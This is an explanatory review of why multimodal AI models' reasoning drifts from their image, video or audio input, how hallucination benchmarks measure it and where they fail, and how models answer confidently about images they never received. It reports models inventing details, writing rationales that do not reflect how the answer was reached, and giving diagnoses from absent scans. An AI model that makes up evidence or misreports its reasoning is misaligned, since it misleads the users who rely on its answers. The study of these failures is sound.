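# Why multimodal AI models' reasoning drifts away from what they see and hear

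## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to lose touch with its input?

Multimodal AI models are language models that accept images, video or sound as well as text. A vision-language model takes pictures or video, while an audio-visual model, which some researchers call omnimodal, takes sound and video together. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train some, called thinking models, to do so at length. This text, called the rationale or chain of thought, often reads like a careful inspection of the input, but it sometimes describes things the input does not contain. A statement that the image, video or sound does not support is called a multimodal hallucination.

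Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) made up an example in *Journey Before Destination* to show a model how to repair a faulty step. The question is whether the woman in a picture is wearing a hat. The rationale begins by correctly stating that there is a woman in the image and that she is standing outside. The next sentence incorrectly describes her as wearing a scarf, when she is wearing a hat and no scarf.

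Suppose the model now answers "yes". The answer is right, so a test that scores only answers would count it as a success, but the written reasoning doesn't support it. Several different faults could have produced the same few lines of reasoning, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### From picture to sentence

A language model cannot use an image's pixels directly. A separate network, the encoder, turns them into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), commonly one for each small patch of the image. A projector then converts those vectors into image tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for pieces of text. The question is split into text tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's input as a single sequence that joins the image tokens and the text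 tokens. Audio-visual models add an encoder for sound, whose output the language model receives along with the video and the question.

From this sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding procedure picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened sequence. For sound *A*, video *V* and a written instruction *X*, *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) gives the probability of an output *Y* as

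$$P(Y \mid A, V, X) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(y_m \mid A, V, X, Y_{<m})$$

that is, the product of the probabilities of its *M* tokens, each one given the sound, the video, the instruction and everything the model has written so far. The input never drops out of the formula. A model does not describe a picture once and then work from the description alone, since the image tokens stay available up to the last word. But the model's own text is in there too, on the same footing as the picture, and nothing marks "she is wearing a scarf" as a guess.

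A video example in *When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows what that can lead to. The question supposes that an electric device did not work and asks whether it was unplugged from the start or the person unplugged it during the video. According to the reference description, the person picks up what looks like a hairdryer and puts it on the floor, and nothing indicates that it was ever plugged in. In the model's rationale, the person plugs the device in, tries to turn it on, and might have unplugged it along the way. The rest of the rationale is sensible if one accepts the invented detail that the device was plugged in. Luo and colleagues argue that recovery from such a slip is nearly impossible, because generation only moves forward and never goes back to check the video. That seems too strong as a claim about mechanism, because the video tokens are still in the model's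 context and a later sentence can contradict an earlier one.

How much each earlier token affects the next depends largely on attention, the central operation of the transformer networks on which these models run. At each layer every token has a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector. The weight that the token at position *t* puts on token *j* is

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

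where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The product of query and key scores how well the two tokens match. The exponential and the division turn these scores into positive shares that add up to one. The layer then sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its share. So an attention weight is one token's share in a mixture, and a model computes many such mixtures at every step, since each layer has several attention "heads" with queries and keys of their own.

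Attention shares add up to one, so picture and text compete for them. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out that the number of image tokens is fixed while the text keeps growing, so the picture's total share tends to shrink unless the model concentrates on it more and more sharply. If every token got equal weight, a 1,000-token picture with a 50-token question would get 95% of the attention at the start and 33% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Real weights are far from equal, but longer text still tends to reduce the picture's share, even if nothing else is wrong.

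Visual attention mass is the total share of attention that goes to the picture. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, average it over the heads of the model's last layer and use it as a proxy for reliance on the image, but they caution that it does not fully characterise what the model does. The choice of layer also matters, since Qian and colleagues compute the same share layer by layer and find the problem in the middle of the network. The measure can also understate reliance on the image. The words of the question usually come after the picture in the sequence, and their vectors have already absorbed information from it, so a late step can draw on the image through them without putting much weight on any image token.

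A model's language prior, its expectation of what text is likely whatever the input shows, competes with the picture. After "She is standing outside. She is wearing a", the word "scarf" is a reasonable guess even without a picture. Luo and colleagues write the score of each next token as the sum of a language term and a visual term, and argue that the language term is much larger in practice. This is a simplification, since a transformer mixes both kinds of information from its early layers on and does not compute the two terms separately. Without the prior, the model could not write a grammatical sentence or make a decent guess at a half-hidden object. The prior does harm when it disagrees with the picture and outweighs it. Uppaal and colleagues call this dominance of language the most common cause of hallucination in vision-language models.

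### Where the phrase "sensory detachment" comes from

Dai, Wu and colleagues use "sensory detachment" in *LatentOmni* (May 2026), a paper on audio-visual models, to describe rationales that lose their connection to the underlying evidence. They attribute it partly to a textual bottleneck, in which converting dense, continuous signals into separate words loses details such as the timing of a sound relative to a movement. They also find that the model attends too little to the raw sound and video. Their remedy is to let the model do part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words.

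The idea of a bottleneck is a little misleading because the model keeps the video tokens after writing its description, so details the description leaves out are still available. A poor description does damage only to the extent that later steps rely on it instead of the tokens. That leaves weak attention to the input as the main explanation. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect to Inform*, found that with suitable prompts vision-language models attend again to the original image tokens late in an answer, without anyone supplying the image again. They describe this ability as dormant and unreliably triggered, which is a different problem from lost information.

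"Sensory detachment" is not an established technical term. Dai and colleagues cite two earlier works for the idea, one of which, by Qian and colleagues, uses its own names, "Reasoning Vision Truth Disconnect" and "visual detachment". Several other names are based on a measured fall in the share of attention on the image. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) uses "visual forgetting" to mean that the model comes to base its decisions on its earlier text instead of visual cues. Chen and colleagues use the same name. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) uses "temporal visual forgetting", and "visual grounding decay" is also in use. "Visual drift", used in *Reflect to Inform*, and "visual thinking drift", which Luo and colleagues use for video, refer more to the text itself, which may be logically sound even though its facts have no basis in the input.

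These two meanings are easy to confuse, but a model can attend less to a picture and still describe it correctly, for instance because it extracted the relevant information early on.

### Four failures behind one correct answer

Three questions need separate answers: whether the model perceived the input correctly, whether its rationale agrees with the input, and whether the evidence cited in the rationale determined the answer. In the example of the woman with the hat, the model can fail on any of these and still answer "yes".

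In misperception, the model misreads the input from the start. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that counts four people as three. In the hat picture, the model might mistake the hat for a scarf tied over the hair and answer "yes" because something covers her head. Many questions can still be answered correctly despite such errors. In one real rationale from Uppaal and colleagues, the model counts five dissolved particles in solution A and four in solution B, and concludes that A has more. The sample annotation marks one of its steps as false. The conclusion would still be correct if A actually held six particles, but not if B held five.

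The cause of a misperception can be hard to identify even when the error is obvious. In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that wrongly calls a bicycle yellow in its first step, with a yellow bus nearby. They attribute the error to linguistic association, but visual confusion between the two neighbouring objects would explain it just as well.

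Drift happens when a model is right at first and wrong later. The hat rationale as written fits this description, because it begins with two true sentences and then mentions a scarf that does not exist. From the scarf, the model might infer that the woman has dressed for the cold and is probably wearing a hat too, and so answer "yes". To be sure that this is drift, we would have to know that the model could make out the detail in the first place, and the simplest check is to ask about it directly. Luo and colleagues report video questions that models answer correctly when they reply at once and get wrong when they reason first. *MIRAGE* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around the same distinction, between hallucinations that come from perception and those that come from reasoning.

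Even when researchers look inside the model, it can be hard to tell reasoning that has lost touch with the input from misperception. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of nearly identical pictures and compared the models' attention with what they wrote. In what the researchers call "perceptual blindness", the model pays hardly any attention to the spot where the pictures differ, and it guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the model attends to the right spot but still gets the object's attributes wrong in its text, which the researchers interpret as a plausible story overriding the visual evidence. But attention to the right spot does not prove that the model made out what was there, so some of these cases may be misperception.

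A model can also invent details without any input. If it never received the picture, it may still report a woman, an outdoor setting and a hat. This failure is called a mirage (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name). The model's "yes" will then be correct about as often as "yes" is the right answer to similar questions.

Unfaithfulness is harder to spot because every sentence in the rationale can be true. If the rationale said "hat" instead of "scarf", it would describe the picture correctly and support the answer, but the model might still have chosen "yes" from the wording of the question and written the description to fit. Faithfulness in this sense means that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer, though the literature uses the word more loosely. Li and colleagues call this behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from perceptual faithfulness, which is the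 agreement of each step with the input. The "visual faithfulness" of Uppaal and colleagues also refers to agreement with the input. The yellow bicycle example is faithful in the behavioural sense, since the false colour leads directly to the false answer.

Agreement with the input is also not enough for grounding, which requires that what the model writes depends on what the input contains. A model that calls every banana yellow will usually agree with the picture, but it may do so without using the picture at all.

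DeepEyes, a model that can zoom into part of an image before it answers, shows what unfaithful reasoning can look like. Asked about the colour of a cart, it writes that the cart is green and picks that option before it calls the zoom tool. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that in 88.0% of questions DeepEyes had stated or implied an answer before the zoom, and that its final answer matched the early one in 95.2% of those. The study concludes that in 83.7% of cases the answer was settled before the close-up arrived. Two comparable models, PixelReasoner and CodeV, gave an early answer in only 21.8% and 8.2% of questions. The figure for DeepEyes makes it doubtful that the close-up had much effect on its answers, though the same pattern would appear if the close-up confirmed a correct first impression. DeepEyes may still have used the picture,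 since it had the full image from the start and the cart may have looked green in it.

Reading the rationale will not settle such cases. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has separate labels for invented details, overlooked details, reliance on language priors, reasoning made up after the fact, and the "lucky guess", a correct answer on invalid grounds. A reader can check most of these against the picture. But the label for reasoning made up after the fact applies when a rationale *appears* to start from its answer, so it would miss a rationale where this doesn't show. To find out what decided the answer, someone has to change the picture or the rationale and see whether the answer changes.

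## How is multimodal hallucination measured?

Checking a sentence against a picture requires a record of what the picture shows. A person can make one by looking, but that is slow when a model has written thousands of sentences, so researchers have mostly built tests that a program can score. These tests replace the question of whether a text is true of the picture with simpler measures, such as the objects named in a caption, "yes" and "no" answers, or marks from another language model. A model can find some way to score well on each measure without getting better at seeing the picture.

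The best-known benchmarks for still images date from 2018 to 2023 (audio-visual models have their own). Researchers still use these benchmarks, but newer models have long since replaced the models tested in the original papers.

### Counting the objects in a caption

The oldest is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions of it:

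$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. A program splits the caption into words and uses a list of synonyms to match them to 80 object classes from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, so "player" becomes "person". An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the image's object labels nor in the captions that people wrote for the image. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both records because people often leave out things they can see, and the labels cover dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "tables".

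Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a bench with a bicycle beside her. One model writes, "A woman in a scarf sits on a bench beside a bicycle and a dog." This caption names four objects from the list (person, bench, bicycle and dog). The photograph has no dog, so the caption's CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/4, or 25%. A second model writes, "A woman sits on a bench." This caption names two objects, both present, and scores 0%. For the two captions together, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/6, about 17%, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1/2.

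The second model gets the better score partly by not mentioning the bicycle. The scarf does not count against the first model, even if the woman isn't wearing one, because scarves are not among the 80 classes. CHAIR would also have missed the invented scarf in Uppaal and colleagues' example.

Short captions tend to score better, so small changes in the instructions can change the score a lot. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, an early open model, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Its captions became about 40% longer and its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. LLaVA also fell behind a model it had narrowly beaten with the first wording.

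One correction is to divide the hallucination score by caption length. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* because their method for reducing hallucination, SAFE, also shortened the captions. Per word of caption, SAFE's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> on LLaVA-1.5 was 0.60%, nearly the same as the 0.62% for a standard way of generating text.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) deals with short captions more directly. It annotates 1,004 images with 337 kinds of object and adds a measure called Cover, the share of an image's annotated objects that a description mentions. In the bench example, the first caption would cover all three objects and the second only two.

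Which model looks better can depend on the measure. On AMBER, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best vision model, covered 67.1% of the objects and Qwen-VL covered 49.4%. Of the objects GPT-4V mentioned, 4.6% were invented, against 5.5% for Qwen-VL. Yet 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions contained at least one invented object, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL, probably because GPT-4V mentioned more objects. AMBER's overall score leaves out Cover, so a model that mentions few objects can still do well on it.

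AMBER also has more than 14,000 yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and whether they touch. The correct answer to every question about whether an object exists is "no", so a model that always answers "no" gets them all right. In free descriptions, AMBER checks only objects, and Wang and colleagues note that the software can misidentify them, for example by counting the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object.

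### Asking yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable alternative to CHAIR. The model is given a photograph and answers questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The usual version has 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent objects.

POPE has three sets of questions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. In the random set, they are chosen by chance. In the popular set, they are the most common objects in the collection, and in the adversarial set, they are the ones that most often appear together with what is in the picture. For example, an adversarial question about a picture of a table laid with plates and knives but no forks might be whether there is a fork. A model that relies on its language prior will tend to answer "yes". InstructBLIP,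 the best of the five models in the 2023 study, got 88.7% of the random questions right but only 74.4% of the adversarial ones.

POPE's main measure is the F1 score. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of present objects that it confirms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7% without using the picture. One of the five models did exactly this on the popular and adversarial questions. LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, and its F1 scores of 67% to 69% were barely higher. An F1 score means little unless the share of "yes" answers is reported with it, as Li and colleagues did.

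The answer key has errors as well. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The errors included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and the ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. InternVL2.5-26B, which had the best average F1 under the original key, fell to tenth of 17 models after the corrections. It answered "yes" more often than most, which had raised its score under the faulty key.

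By these figures, a model that saw every image perfectly would score between 84% and 94% on POPE's adversarial questions. It would lose about 6% to wrong labels, and another 11% would depend on how it interpreted the ambiguous cases. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small model by current standards, already scores 87.6% on these questions, along with 92.1% on the random ones and 89.1% on the popular ones. POPE can therefore hardly show whether a stronger model is better.

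POPE can still expose weaknesses. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRIT-3B, a small reasoning model, scores about 78% on all three sets. Ding and Zhang found that DeepEyes, the model that can zoom in, got 81.8% of the adversarial questions right with its tools and 87.3% without them. They observe that models tend to report absent objects when looking at a close-up. But Ding and Zhang also count missing answers as wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

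It is less clear how well a model's yes-or-no answers predict what it will write in a longer response. Li and colleagues compared models' answers with their captions and found good agreement. InstructBLIP confirmed every object it had mentioned in its captions, but MiniGPT-4 failed to confirm 73 of the 1,034 it had mentioned.

### Editing the picture

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu et al., 2023) tests whether a model's answer changes when the picture does. It has 346 images and 1,129 yes/no questions. Experts altered 181 of the images by flipping them, masking parts, or changing colours, objects or text. Some questions require the picture, such as whether two circles are the same size. Others the model may be able to answer from memory, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. If someone edits a map of the two states so that the answer changes, a model that relies on memory will answer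 incorrectly.

The benchmark measures accuracy in three ways. The first is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the second is the share of images for which it gets every question right, which penalises contradictory answers. The strictest, question-pair accuracy, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly for every version of the picture. A model that always says "yes" fails any pair whose answers differ, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. In 2023, GPT-4V had the best pair accuracy at 31.4%, and the other models were all below 16%.

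Of the five benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing grounding, because a model that ignores the picture can't keep changing its answer correctly. But two correct answers in a pair don't show which part of the picture the model used, or whether it could describe that part accurately. The benchmark also includes some questions without a picture, for which an uncertain answer is acceptable.

### Using another model as the judge

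MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions about details of pictures, such as colours, numbers and positions, including some about things that are not there. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, had GPT-4 rate the answers. Their version of GPT-4 could not take images, so it used a list of the objects in the picture and a reference answer written by a person. In one comparison, it agreed with human judges 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination.

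A later check in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) was less favourable. A manual review of wins and losses from the paper's own experiments disagreed with the score in about 20% of cases, with some hallucinations marked as correct and some valid answers marked as hallucinations. The paper attributed these errors to the text-only description, because a judge that can't see the image can't confirm a true detail that the description leaves out. Its remedy was to give the judge the image too.

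Such a judge also makes mistakes. *HalluScope* (2026) tests how well models can classify the hallucinations in a text, and on one of its measures Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of only 67.6% and GPT-5 62.7%. Classifying hallucinations is harder than deciding whether an answer contains any error, but a judge would have to do something similar with a long rationale.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. This may have helped SAFE, which scored 3.55 on it, compared with 1.69 for the next best method. SAFE's results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Zhao and colleagues themselves advise caution about the MMHal-Bench result, because it comes from 96 questions and a single GPT-based judge that may favour SAFE's careful style.

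### Which tests still separate the strongest models?

POPE no longer distinguishes well between leading models, and AMBER left little room for improvement even in 2023, when GPT-4V scored 91.4 out of 100. Ma et al. and Zhao et al. still used CHAIR and MMHal-Bench in 2026, but they tested small open models.

HallusionBench still shows some differences between models. In a comparison that Alibaba's Qwen team published with its Qwen3.5 models in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.1, GPT-5.2 65.2, Gemini 3 Pro 68.6, Kimi K2.5 69.8 and the largest Qwen3.5 model 71.4. Size made little difference within the Qwen family: in Qwen's results for its smaller models, one with 27 billion parameters scored 70.0 and one with 122 billion scored 67.6. The test has 1,129 questions, so chance alone can easily move a score by two or three points. It can distinguish the top of this list from the bottom, but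 not models with adjacent scores. The scores also can't be compared with GPT-4V's 31.4%, because Qwen's table doesn't specify which of the three accuracies it uses.

The gaps are much wider on *CDH-Bench* (2026), which scores models separately on pictures that fit common sense and pictures that contradict it. On its yes/no questions about ordinary pictures, GPT-5.4 got 93.3% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.7%. On the pictures that contradict common sense, GPT-5.4 fell to 63.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90.3%. A test with only ordinary pictures would have ranked GPT-5.4 above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

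Rankings also vary from one benchmark to another. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports overall hallucination rates of 27.7% for GPT-5.2 and 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 on HallusionBench. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, had a rate of 32.7%, very close to Gemini 3 Pro's. The differences in ranking suggest that these tests don't all measure a single tendency to hallucinate. Newer flagship models have since replaced most of those named here, so these scores describe the field earlier in 2026.

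### Same accuracy, different reasoning

None of the five benchmarks checks whether each step of a rationale is true. Imagine a photograph of a bus shelter. The pavement is wet, and a woman in a light jacket is holding an umbrella. A red bicycle leans against the shelter, and a clock shows ten past four. Nobody else is in the picture, and the sky isn't visible. Two models answer three questions about it:

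| Question and correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Has it rained recently? (Yes) | "The pavement is wet, and the woman has an umbrella. Yes." | "Dark clouds fill the sky, and people are wearing raincoats. Yes." |
| Is there a bicycle? (Yes) | "A red bicycle is leaning against the shelter. Yes." | "A man is locking his bicycle to a post. Yes." |
| Is it before four o'clock? (No) | "The clock shows ten to four. Yes." | "The clock shows ten to four. Yes." |

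Both models get two of the three questions right, so a test that scores only answers rates them equally. But three of model A's four observations are true, while all four of model B's are false.

CHAIR would give both models' rationales a perfect score of 0%, so it would not help here. It counts "woman", "people" and "man" as "person", and the picture contains a person. The umbrella, the bicycle and the clock are also in the picture, while clouds, raincoats and posts are not among the 80 object classes CHAIR checks. A judge like the one in MMHal-Bench could catch the raincoats if it read the whole rationale, but without the image it would need a description detailed enough to rule them out.

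Scores for answers may still be informative about the reasoning. Ma and colleagues measured hallucination separately in the reasoning and the answers of the model R1-Onevision-7B, and found a correlation above 0.96 between the two rates. This makes sense when the answer is a long description that repeats much of the reasoning, but a one-word answer contains far less of it. Some newer tests assess the reasoning more directly. RH-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, takes the length of the reasoning into account, and other methods score each step.

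An edited picture, as in HallusionBench, might separate the two models. Suppose the edit dries the pavement and removes the umbrella, so that the correct answer to the first question becomes "no". If model B had guessed, it would probably answer "yes" again and fail the pair. But it may have based its original answer on the wet pavement and only given the wrong reasons. It would then correctly change its answer and get full marks, even though everything it wrote about the original picture was false.

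## Can a model explain an image it was never given?

Editing a picture can test whether a model's answer depends on what the picture shows. A simpler test is to ask the question without the picture. When researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for the number on a licence plate without sending a photograph, it replied that the plate was from Texas and read BYR 3342.

The example comes from *Mirage*, a March 2026 paper by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues. They call a description of a missing image a mirage only if the model gives no sign of doubt. Different models make up different images. When asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook details. Models also answer questions about recordings with the sound removed.

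### How often do models describe missing images?

Asadi and colleagues wrote a test called Phantom-0, which has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The models received only the text of each question. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

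This way of counting is crude, since a one-word reply such as "Spanish" would count as a mirage without describing anything. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a smaller judge model and compared its labels with human ones. Its labels matched the human ones well when the image was blank, but it counted far too many mirages when the model had received the wrong image. Phantom-0 has no wrong images, so its results are probably less affected.

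The wording of the prompt matters more. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models detected missing images more often in consumer chat apps than through the programming interface, but the line "Number of attachments: 1" was enough to undo this. The 60% figure therefore applies to bare questions sent through a programming interface. Automated systems also use the models this way, and a failed upload can easily go unnoticed there.

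A model can diagnose a disease from a medical image it was never given. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, though none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including moles, brain scans and heart tracings. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

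This experiment used a single model, and the prompt may have encouraged the bias, because people who ask for a diagnosis of a mole usually have some reason to worry. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that images end up in training collections because they show something noteworthy, so the image a model rates as most likely often shows disease. GPT-5 made the opposite error in one Phantom-0 example, reporting clear lungs on a chest X-ray it was never given, which could be just as dangerous for a patient.

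### Why did OpenAI find a much lower rate?

In August 2025, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5, according to *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 was among the models with high mirage rates on Phantom-0.

Training probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model on requests that lacked something important, such as an image, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not do the task. The CharXiv test closely resembles those tasks. The 9% figure is also for GPT-5 with reasoning, whereas Asadi and colleagues tested some GPT models both with and without reasoning.

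The questions and the scoring differ too. A value on an unseen chart is hard to guess, but a model can answer "What is the common name of this plant?" by naming a typical plant. OpenAI counted replies that a classifier marked as deceptive, which may be a narrower category than replies that express no doubt. Telling how much each difference matters would require running the same models on both sets of questions.

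GPT-5's improvement did not fully carry over to its successor. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to make up answers about missing images. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this instruction cannot say that the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. An instruction to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45% to 90%.

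Ahmed and colleagues also offer an explanation of why mirages arise at all. In ordinary training every question comes with the right image, so nothing teaches the model what to do without one. A model that ignored images entirely would pay only a limited price. For a question *Q*, an image *V* and an answer *A*, its best achievable training loss would be higher by

$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

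Here *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, first given only the question and then given the image as well. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training hardly favours a model that uses the image over one that doesn't.

In line with this account, further training on ordinary questions with the right images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate to 96%. But the training answers were typically three tokens long, so the model may mostly have learned to be brief. The instruction to answer directly had almost the same effect.

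### How much accuracy is left without the image?

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images or video. They define the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept about 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

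The score does not allow for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 75% of four-option questions right with the images and 25% without them. Its mirage score is 25/75, or 33%, although 25% is what it would get by picking options at random. On yes/no questions, where random guessing gets half the answers right, a model that scores 70% with images would have a mirage score of 71% with no knowledge at all. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology test VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions. A simple correction subtracts the chance level *c* from both accuracies:

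$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c}$$

For the first model this gives zero, as it should. The correction makes a clear difference on MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of 2,000 medical questions with five options each (*c* = 20%). The first two columns come from figures in *Mirage*, and the other two follow from them:

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
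|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Even after the correction, more than half of the above-chance accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could have come from the text alone. The paper claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. Gemini 3 Pro's figures here don't fit that claim, since its accuracy was 37.9% without images and the images added 39.9 points. Its figures for MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, don't fit either, perhaps because these counts come from a separate run.

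Models that scored well without images may still have detected that the images were missing. The multiple-choice prompts required exactly one answer, so pointing out the missing image would only have lowered a model's score. The prompts also named the benchmark, which alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in a separate check on two benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the models had learned patterns in the benchmarks, or even some of the questions, from public data.

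### How did a text-only model beat radiologists?

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the public questions and their answers. On unseen test questions, it scored higher than every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

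The result shows that many answers in ReXVQA can be worked out from the questions and options alone. For example, one finding might nearly always be correct when it appears among the options. A model can learn such patterns from 100,000 examples, so a high score on this benchmark is not good evidence that a model can read X-rays. A convincing explanation is not good evidence either, since this model wrote convincing explanations without ever having processed an image.

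But the result does not show that the other models ignored the X-rays. Neither the radiologists nor the frontier models had targeted training on 100,000 questions to find patterns in the answer key. A model that can answer a question from its text may also still use the image when it has one. When Ahmed and colleagues tested five other models on 500 of the questions, average accuracy was 74% with the X-rays and 61% without them, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The X-rays helped, but accuracy can't show whether the models used the text or the X-ray for questions they could answer either way.

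### What changes when a model is told to guess?

Benchmark designers have long told models to guess without an image to find questions that don't need one. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. In the guessing condition, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to give its best guess and a reason. The model was less accurate in this condition on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five.

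The researchers think the model works in two ways. When it is told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the information in the question. When nobody mentions the missing image, it behaves as if it had one, making up a picture based on subtler patterns in the wording or the benchmark. Asked about a shadow on a lung, the model might pick the most common disease if told there is no X-ray, but otherwise it might describe the kind of X-ray that usually goes with such a question.

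This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the extra instruction also asked for a reason and contradicted an earlier sentence that told the model to use the provided image. Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential. The lower accuracy means that a screening test based on guessing can miss questions that models can answer from the text.

Their own filter, B-Clean, therefore leaves out the warning. Each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 74% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM, 75% in MMMU-Pro and 77% in MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on the first two benchmarks.

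Luck affects this filter too. If three models pick at random among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would remove the question. Ahmed and colleagues found that in their own test of five models, the rule removed 61% of multiple-choice questions, while pure guessing would have removed 70%. Only 17.5% of open-ended questions, which are much harder to guess, met the rule for removal.

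The filter also makes the remaining scores misleadingly low. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its answers when given the image will score zero. This may be why GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% that random guessing would give with five options. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

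### Do newer models still answer without the image?

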